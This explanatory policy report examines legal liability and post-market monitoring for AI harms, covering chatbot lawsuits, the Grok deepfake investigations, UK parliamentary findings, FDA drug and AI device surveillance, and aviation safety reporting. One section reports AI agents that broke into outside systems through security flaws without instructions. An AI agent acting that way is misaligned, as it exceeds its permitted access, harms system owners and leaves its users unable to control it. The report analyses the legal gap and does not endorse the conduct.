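How far existing law reaches depends on the priorities of whoever runs the enforcing agency as well as on the law's wording. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. In December 2024, the FTC finalized an order that barred the company from selling a review-writing service. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Congress had not changed the statute in between.

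### Chatbots and self-harm

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that ran Character.AI, in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she relied mainly on negligence and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries from defective products.

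The company replied that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage. The judge also allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. These rulings did not bind other courts.

Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, 15 months after the suit began. The family got a remedy, but no appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech, so the next family to sue will have to argue both points again. The lawsuits may still have made Character Technologies more careful. In late 2025, while several were pending, it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with chatbots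 on Character.AI.

State governments have since also started to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. This is partly a deception claim, and the law on deception is more settled, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT is a product.

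In the UK, the main statute, the Online Safety Act, did not cover every chatbot. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) is the transcript of a February hearing at which Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act applies to search services, regulated pornography sites and services where users interact with one another. A chatbot that involves none of these is outside the Act, even if it encourages self-harm. Narayan thought the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots, but the government had asked Parliament for powers to cover the rest.

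### Sexual deepfakes

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok published the results. Many of the images showed women who had not consented, and some appeared to show children. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Both investigations relied on laws that predated the episode and were not specific to AI.

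The criminal law was less ready. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already a crime in England and Wales, but making one of an adult was not. In June 2025 Parliament passed an offense of creating such an image or asking someone else to create it, but the government had not yet brought it into force when the Grok images appeared, and did so only on February 6, 2026. So even after a legislature finds a gap and passes a law to fill it, victims can wait more than seven months for protection. Narayan also told the committee that the government was making clear that developers would face separate criminal liability over their models' ability to create child sexual abuse material.

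American lawmakers had acted earlier. Nearly all states have banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, as Curl and Rozenshtein report. In May 2025, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish them, but it gave platforms a year to prepare for its rule requiring removal within 48 hours. In January 2026, a victim could therefore ask prosecutors to pursue the person who posted the image, but could not yet use the removal rule against X.

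| Harm | Law used | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring (Workday) | Discrimination law | 3 years and 9 months so far | No ruling on whether the software discriminated |
| False claims (DoNotPay) | FTC Act | Under 5 months from the announcement to the final order | A small payment and limits on future claims |
| Self-harm (Character.AI) | Negligence and product liability | 15 months | A settlement, with the main legal questions still open |
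| Sexual deepfakes (Grok, in the UK) | Online Safety Act, then a new offense | Weeks to open an inquiry; over 7 months to bring the new offense into force | An inquiry, and a crime that covers later images |

Existing law worked best against deception, because companies make their claims in public and regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. It was slow to address biased hiring and self-harm, because victims had to bring the cases themselves and courts first had to decide how old legal categories applied. In England and Wales, the law did not cover making deepfakes until Parliament created a new offense, although the rules on sharing them and on platforms already covered part of the harm.

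### When an AI agent breaks in and nobody meant it to

The legislators who wrote the laws against hacking assumed that a person would decide to break in. Fischer and Presta point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or went beyond the access they had. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must similarly show that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorized.

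In 2026, agents from several AI companies entered outside systems without instructions to do so. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect health statistics from a government website. The site refuses the request, so the agent gets in through a security flaw it finds. It is hard to say who has committed a crime.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for statistics, and the agent breaks into a computer system to get them without the user's knowledge. The agent cannot be guilty, because the law does not treat it as a person. The user did not intend the break-in. If the user had ordered it, the user would clearly be guilty, because the agent would be a tool like any other hacking program. The developer may have known that its agents sometimes do this, but knowingly taking that risk is recklessness, and the hacking statute requires intent.

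The case of Robert Morris shows how far American computer crime law can reach. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another and crashed thousands of them. He argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access the computers. Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers, even though he did not pick each one, whereas a company that trains a general-purpose assistant has no such aim.

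Prosecutors might argue that a company is willfully blind if it keeps running an agent that has already broken into several systems, and that argument gets stronger with each incident. But willful blindness usually means deliberately avoiding knowledge of a particular fact, and the company often can't know which computer its agent will enter next.

Civil law fills only part of the gap. Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but must prove the same intentional access and, in most cases, a loss of at least $5,000. A negligence claim does not require intent, but courts are often unwilling to award damages for purely financial loss. Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported break-ins exposed no personal data, and that the companies mostly bear no responsibility for them.

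In Bennett Moses's terms, the hacking laws now cover too little. Removing the requirement of intent would make them cover too much, because that requirement protects people who reach a private page by accident. Without it, someone whose AI assistant followed a faulty link could be guilty of a crime. A narrower solution would leave the hacking offense unchanged and penalize companies that fail to take reasonable precautions with their AI agents. Australia has proposed a "failure to prevent" offense.

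Harmless break-ins may not need any criminal penalty, but the lack of intent would also protect the company if its agent shut down a hospital's computers. Physically injured patients could sue for negligence, but prosecutors would probably have no hacking case.

### The dispute over existing law in the UK

The British government holds that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other technology. Narayan told the committee that an organization has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or linear regression, a standard statistical method. People who suffer harm can sue for breach of contract or for a tort such as negligence, complain to the data protection regulator, or use employment law.

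After an inquiry lasting more than a year, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The report called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that people would suffer harm without being able to get redress.

Existing law can fail to reach harms from AI partly because people don't know AI was involved. Without that knowledge, nobody can seek redress, as Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE explained at an earlier hearing, transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). People have a right to information about a fully automated decision, but no equivalent right when a human takes part in it. Lefley cited Home Office evidence that facial recognition software was 100 times more inaccurate for Black women than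 for white women. Police had used it for more than a year, with no duty to tell the people they arrested. Equality law bans discrimination, but it does little for someone who can't find out whether the software played a part in their case.

The committee also found that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, even though those organizations are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. Railroad law once had a similar problem. Bennett Moses describes an 1842 American ruling that made railroad workers bear the risk of accidents, partly because the judge thought this would keep everyone safer. Inventors later developed air brakes and automatic couplers, which only the railroads could install, but the railroads had little reason to pay for them. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress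 required the equipment and barred railroads without it from arguing that workers had accepted the risk. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool is in a somewhat similar position to those workers, since it usually can't retrain the model.

Some of the committee's other concerns are about enforcement. Computer Weekly reports that at least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, that none is dedicated to it, and that they need more money and closer cooperation. Funding would help whether or not Parliament passed a new law. But more staff would not give regulators new powers, and UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's announcement of its findings, states that they have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones.

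The government says it will act where it finds gaps, but Narayan, the minister, admitted to not having seen a single assessment covering all of AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. The government had looked closely at online safety, found the chatbot problem and acted on it, but Narayan could not say whether regulators outside the department had done the same. Lefley supported a proposal for an AI authority with a continuing duty to check whether existing laws were sufficient, which would suit the incremental approach.

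The committee wanted much more than that, including a dedicated AI law, an independent regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on very powerful AI that could escape human control, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Not all of these recommendations follow from the gaps the committee found. A duty to disclose the use of AI and a rule on developers' liability would together deal with many of the problems that individual victims face. The argument for prior approval rests more on the committee's warning that AI can cause harm very quickly and at a huge scale. Compensation for such harm may come too late. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose, which would include those in the EU.

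The government had two months to reply. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

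## How well do medical regulators catch harms after release?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took serious safety action on about a third of the new drugs it approved between 2001 and 2010, usually several years after approval. Its monitoring of medical devices that use AI is much weaker, partly because its reporting forms suit machines that break, while AI software can become less accurate without breaking.

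### Why trials miss rare harms

A drug might cause liver failure even if none of the 3,000 patients in its trial suffers it. If the true risk is *p*, the chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Statisticians usually treat 3/*n* as the upper limit on the risk and call this the rule of three. With 3,000 patients, the risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If two million people then took the drug, as many as 2,000 of them could suffer liver failure.

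Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs*. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the risk could still be 1 in 333, and a six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop. Trial patients are also carefully selected, according to *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases*, so the people who later take the drug may be older or sicker.

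Larger trials would catch more rare reactions before approval, but they would have to be very large. For a reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 patients, and a single case would not prove that the drug caused the reaction. Trials of that size would delay useful treatments, so regulators approve drugs while some uncertainty remains and keep looking for harm afterwards.

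### From a doctor's report to a warning

Most monitoring after release begins with passive surveillance. A doctor or patient suspects that a drug caused an illness and reports it to the manufacturer or the regulator, who adds the report to a database. The FDA's database received 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*. With so many reports, regulators use software to find combinations of drug and reaction that appear suspiciously often.

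One common method is the *proportional reporting ratio*. It compares a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. In this invented example, the reaction is liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 (*a*) | 980 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 (*c*) | 99,800 (*d*) | 100,000 |

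The ratio is [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]. Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.2% of the reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 10.

A high ratio can be a fluke when there are only a few reports, so the European Medicines Agency (EMA) used a stricter rule when it tested the method in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010). A combination counted as a signal only if there were at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 6.3 to 15.8, well above 1, so the combination counts as a signal.

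A signal prompts assessors to read the individual reports and check whether the illness began after the patient took the drug and whether something else could explain it. If they conclude that the drug is probably responsible, the regulator can change the label, add a prominent "boxed" warning or take the drug off the market.

The ratio does not measure how dangerous the drug is, because it leaves out the number of people who took it. The ratio would be 10 whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 users of the new drug, which is 1 in every 500, or from 10 million, which is 1 in every 500,000. Regulators can use prescriptions and sales to estimate how many people take a drug, but they have no comparable figure for most uses of general-purpose AI.

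Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a news story about the new drug prompted 20 more reports of liver failure, the ratio would almost double, to 19.6, although the drug had not changed. A scandal about another product can hide a real problem. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, calls this "masking" in its slides. If a different drug attracted 2,000 reports of liver failure, liver failure would make up about 2.2% of the reports about other drugs, and the new drug's ratio would fall from 10 to about 0.9. The MHRA has since replaced the ratio with a more elaborate statistical method, but it lists masking as a concern for that method too.

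EMA's researchers tested how much the ratio adds to regulators' usual methods by looking back at 191 drugs whose official product information had gained new side effects between September 2003 and March 2007. Of the 405 important side effects, the ratio would have flagged 217, or 54%, before the usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged another 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. It also produced 1,561 signals that someone would have had to assess, about seven for each side effect caught early.

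EMA concluded that regulators should use the ratio alongside their other methods. The agency's test could include only side effects that somebody eventually recognized, so it cannot show how many harms every method missed.

### Most reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients and could compare their findings with the reports in the official system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%.

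Some underreporting does little harm, because a regulator doesn't need thousands of reports that a well-known drug causes nausea. But in the 19 studies that looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median underreporting rate was still 85%. Doctors can fail to report even reactions that are hard to overlook, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study that found 674 cases in Canada over six years, of which only 4% had reached the national monitoring program.

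Under-reporting delays detection. If only 6% of cases lead to a report, an average of about 50 patients will have a reaction before the regulator receives the three reports that the EMA's rule required. At 15%, the average is about 20, and either number is tolerable for a rash but too high for liver failure.

Better training for health professionals might reduce under-reporting of adverse drug reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Reports have increased since Hazell and Shakir's review, but regulators may still not hear about most serious reactions. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026), the increase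 in the EU's database seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions, and the true extent of under-reporting is still unknown.

Passive surveillance still detects many harms. About two thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009 relied on individual case reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. When the harm is a rare and distinctive illness, reports of a small fraction of cases can be enough to detect it.

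Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, tracked the safety signals that the FDA found in its reports between 2008 and 2019. Of the 603 signals, the FDA had resolved 68.5% by December 2021, and it took regulatory action on 78% of those it resolved (Physician's Weekly, 2022). That leaves about 190 signals that were still open at least two years after the FDA had reported them.

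Some of the FDA's actions may have been mistakes. RAPS's *Study highlights lack of transparency* reports that published research supported only about a third of the actions that Dhodapkar and colleagues checked. The FDA may have had good evidence that it did not publish, or it may have acted on weak evidence, and outsiders can't tell which. A needless warning can scare patients away from a drug that would help them.

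### How long a warning takes

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) is the best-known study of how long after approval regulators act on a drug's safety problems. It followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings, and public safety communications. It found 123 of these events, affecting 71 drugs (32%). For those drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

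Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Drug Discovery & Development's *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* identifies the drugs as the arthritis drug Bextra and the irritable bowel syndrome drug Zelnorm, which both posed heart risks, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva, which was linked to a rare and fatal brain infection. In the other cases, the FDA usually left the drug on sale and told doctors and patients more about its dangers.

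Joseph Ross, a co-author of the study, told MDedge that the safety communications showed the FDA was doing a good job of following new drugs. A critic could reply that patients took some of these drugs for years without knowing the risks. Both views can be right, but the study can't settle how well monitoring works overall, because a drug without a warning may be safe or may have a danger nobody has noticed.

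*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 that received "accelerated approval," which lets the FDA approve a drug on earlier and less certain evidence of benefit. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Unlike Downing and colleagues, the newer study counted ordinary additions to the warnings section of a label, so its results don't show that these drugs were twice as dangerous as the ones in the earlier study or that the FDA had become twice as fast. Such additions applied to 33 of the drugs, and only six drugs received a new boxed warning.

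### Vioxx

Passive surveillance works worst when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the standard example. Many people who took it were older patients with arthritis, a group in which heart attacks are already common, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug.

Vioxx went on sale in the US in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in 2002. A later trial, which was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, found about twice as many heart attacks,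 strokes and similar events among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug in September 2004.

In 2005 David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and several colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how likely the patients were to develop heart disease without the drug. Even the low figure is very high for a drug that had passed its trials and was being monitored continuously. Graham's team had also found the increased risk in ordinary medical records from a large Californian health care provider, but nobody was searching those records routinely.

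According to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, the public outcry over Vioxx led to demands for a better way to detect harms from drugs after their release. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system to do this.

### Searching health records

Sentinel, the FDA's main system for active surveillance, uses insurance claims to compare people who took a drug with people who did not. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how it works. Insurers convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA wants to study a drug, the center sends each insurer the same program to run, then combines the summary results they return. This lets the FDA use the data without collecting everyone's medical history in one place. In April 2024 the system covered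 128.7 million people whose records were still being updated.

Sentinel can show how many people took a drug, which passive reports cannot. For example, a published report described an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, one of a group of heart drugs called beta-blockers. A single case could not show how often this happened, so the FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how many of them developed low blood sugar. Based on this and other evidence, it then approved new warnings for all beta-blockers.

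The FDA worked on 86 studies through Sentinel from 2022 to 2024. The studies contributed to one product withdrawal and four label changes. Another 17 led the FDA to conclude that no action was necessary, which shows that good monitoring can also reveal when a suspected danger doesn't justify a rule.

Monitoring can also help a regulator remove a rule. From 2015, an FDA safety program required regular blood tests for people taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously lower white blood cell counts. The FDA re-examined the program in 2023, partly with data from Sentinel, and ended it in June 2025. Supporters of early but reversible rules hope for this kind of correction, although this one took about ten years.

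Sentinel is much better at checking suspicions than at producing new ones. After successful pilot studies in 2022, the FDA began using it routinely to scan for unexpected problems with widely used new drugs. By the end of 2024, only two of these scans had produced alerts that the FDA investigated, and it closed both without a full evaluation. The scans mostly confirmed what trials had already found. That is reassuring about the drugs, but most of Sentinel's useful work still started with a doctor's report, a published case or a concern from the approval process.

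Sentinel often can't answer the FDA's safety questions. The FDA considered using it for 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021 and judged it insufficient for 197 of them, or 60%, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* (Maro et al., 2023) reports that the FDA evaluated the other 133. A major reason Sentinel was insufficient was the lack of clinical detail. An insurance claim shows that a patient had a blood test, but usually not the result. The FDA has begun adding hospital and clinic records to fill this gap. If neither Sentinel nor the ordinary reports are good enough to study a serious risk, the FDA can order the manufacturer to carry out a study.

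For medical implants, the best counts of how many patients received a device often come from registries, which record each operation and whether the patient later needed another. In 2007, data from Australia's national joint registry showed that surgeons were having to replace the ASR unusually often. The ASR was a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. An individual surgeon might have seen a few failures and blamed the operation or the patient, but the registry data allowed the ASR to be compared with every other hip that Australian surgeons used. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in late 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, almost three years after the first statistical warning. By then, about 93,000 people had received one.

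The US version of the ASR had reached the market through 510(k), a route in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *From Registry to Reality* (2025) notes that an Institute of Medicine report called for abolishing this route because it could not assure safety and effectiveness. Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the US now reach the market through 510(k).

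### AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). These devices typically help doctors find tumors on scans or predict which patients are at risk. A 510(k) clearance does not require a company to test its device on new patients. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) summarizes a review of 903 AI devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned the test before collecting the data, and 2% were randomized trials.

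Because these devices get so little testing before sale, monitoring afterwards has to catch more problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, does this. The database had 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on the 823 AI devices studied. Of these reports, 594 were about two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and an app that measures blood sugar.

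These numbers don't show that the two products were the worst. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often people used each device, and that the companies behind these two may have been more careful about reporting. A device with few reports isn't necessarily safe, either. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

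Many reports lacked basic information:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters more for AI than for most equipment because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. Some reports were also misleading. The database listed two deaths, but the person reporting each death did not think the device had caused it. In another report, software that analyzes blood flow to the heart had apparently missed a patient's heart disease, but the manufacturer found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

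Recalls are a second source of evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. In a model that adjusted for other differences, devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

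A later study gives weaker support for the idea that more testing before sale would have prevented many of these recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. Recalls affected 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference was smaller and very uncertain once they adjusted for other factors. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated that the chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the two ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely.

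Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggested that investors may push these companies to launch products too soon. Another possible explanation is that more hospitals use large companies' products, so more people can notice a fault. It is hard to choose between the two explanations without figures on use.

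Ren and colleagues searched for each device in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found nothing in either, so a regulator watching only these public sources would have had no warning of about half of the recalls. The median recall came 458 days after the FDA authorized the device, much sooner than the 4.2 years for drug warnings, but recalls, unlike boxed warnings, may concern minor faults.

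*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 5.2% of AI devices had reports of harm or malfunction and 5.8% had recalls, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. Software that reads scans may well be less dangerous than a surgical tool, but the rates would also be low if doctors could not tell when the software was wrong.

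### Why the forms miss a gradual loss of accuracy

US device manufacturers must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. This rule works for a pump that stops or a hip implant that comes loose, because someone can examine the broken part. Babic and colleagues explain why it does not suit a device that gives probabilities. Suppose an AI tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The tool may have worked perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, something is clearly wrong, and no report about a single patient could reveal it.

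A tool can also start out accurate and get worse without any part of the device failing. The patients may change, for example if a hospital begins to treat many more elderly people than the tool's training data included. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, as it might when a new treatment makes an old warning sign less important.

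Suppose a tool that finds strokes on brain scans used to miss 10% of them and now misses 20%. A hospital that sees 20 stroke patients a year would have about four misses instead of two, which could easily be bad luck. A doctor who noticed a miss would probably treat it as an ordinary error, because the tool was never perfect. Across 50 similar hospitals, misses would rise from about 100 to 200 a year, far too large an increase to be chance. But someone would see it only if they collected results from many hospitals and checked them against the patients' final diagnoses.

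Babic and colleagues suggest that doctors may also stop trusting a poor tool and ignore it. Those doctors would have little reason to tell the manufacturer, and the regulator would never hear about the problem.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results and whether accuracy differs between groups. They also discuss an alternative, a label like the nutrition label on food, which would describe the patients the company tested the device on. A hospital in California could learn from the label that a tool had been tested only on white men in New York, but not that its accuracy had fallen since then.

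Regulators have started to work on the problem. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift. In Britain, stricter rules on post-market surveillance for all medical devices took effect in June 2025, and the MHRA has been using a program called AI Airlock to explore ways to monitor AI devices. But the FDA's request does not require manufacturers to measure anything, and manufacturers following surveillance rules will detect drift only if they can find out what happened to the patients.

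### Monitoring with and without prior approval

Medical monitoring follows a review before release, so its record is a limited guide to AI systems that go on sale without one. Drug trials stop many dangerous products from reaching the public, so the safety events that Downing and colleagues counted came only from drugs that had passed. Without the trials, more harmful drugs would probably have gone on sale, and the same monitoring system would have had more harm to find.

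Regulators also learn which harms to look for when they review a product for approval. By the end of 2024 the FDA had chosen to use Sentinel instead of a manufacturer's study to examine 26 serious risks from 11 drugs, and the agency had identified 23 of those risks by the time it first approved the drug involved. For example, the FDA already knew that ustekinumab might lead to serious infections because it suppresses the immune system. The agency used Sentinel to check that risk in patients with Crohn's disease and decided that the existing warnings were adequate. An AI regulator that had never reviewed a product would have to work out which harms to look for.

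The FDA can also act on what it finds without waiting for a new law, so the 4.2-year median from Downing and colleagues covers the whole time from approval to a warning or withdrawal. Under the incremental approach to AI, a regulator that confirmed a harm might still have to persuade a legislature to fill a legal gap. The break-even delay in the invented example about the value of waiting was about 4.4 years. The two figures are close only by coincidence, but the FDA's record suggests that delays of this length are realistic even for an experienced regulator with strong powers.

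AI-enabled medical devices are a closer test of monitoring with little prior review, since many reached the market without a clinical study. Their record is not encouraging, though they still had to go through the FDA. Unlike a general-purpose chatbot, each device also has a narrow medical purpose against which someone can check its results.

In some ways monitoring could work better for AI than for drugs. Companies that run AI models on their own servers can record how people use them in real time and change a model for every user at once. A drug company has no record of what happens after a patient takes a pill. There is little sign of this advantage in medical AI yet, perhaps because hospitals have to install updates and some of the devices include hardware. When Lee and colleagues ended their study in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been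 open for more than three years.

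## What do aviation and road safety show about learning from failures?

Medical regulators often struggle to notice that a product is doing harm. Transport regulators usually notice harm more easily, because plane crashes are obvious, but some of their worst failures came after they had received clear warnings. Transport regulation also provides the closest test so far of the incremental approach to AI. The US government has let companies put self-driving cars on public roads without first getting its approval for the software, and relies on crash reports and recalls to deal with problems.

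### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft and pilots, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), works out what caused an accident. The NTSB has to investigate all civil aviation accidents in the country, as its chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It can recommend changes but can't order anyone to make them. The separation matters because the regulator's own decisions sometimes contribute to an accident, and an agency that investigated itself might prefer to blame the pilot.

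Accidents are too rare to reveal every danger, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it works. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA stamps the date on the strip of the form that has the reporter's name, returns the strip without keeping a copy, and removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. A pilot can therefore prove that he or she sent a report, but the FAA can't find out who wrote it. However, NASA passes on reports about crimes and accidents with the names included.

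The FAA may still learn about a pilot's mistake in some other way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was unintentional;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
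- the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

This is much narrower than a general amnesty. The original immunity was broader, and in the late 1970s the FAA tried to cut it back because it hindered enforcement. The aviation community objected strongly, and the agency softened its proposal.

People who do not fear punishment can also help investigators find the real cause. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew who landed on a taxiway instead of the runway in 2017. The crew reported the mistake through a similar voluntary program and spoke freely about it. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so they could see only the taxiway lights. If the crew had kept quiet, another crew might have made the same mistake.

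Airlines share flight data as well. By 2018 a joint FAA-industry program was combining safety data from operators that accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations. An individual airline might see a problem once or twice and dismiss it, but the combined data can show that it is happening across the industry.

### Has the system made flying safer?

In 1997 two national commissions called for an 80% cut in the US aviation accident rate by 2007, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That year the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for risks in safety data before they caused accidents. The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits the team with only part of the drop, and also mentions new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

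Flying was already getting safer long before 1997. The Flight Safety Foundation has published worldwide estimates of a passenger's risk of dying on a flight:

| Period | Risk of death per flight | Change from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | −53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | −42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | −52% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | −66% |
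| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | −42% |

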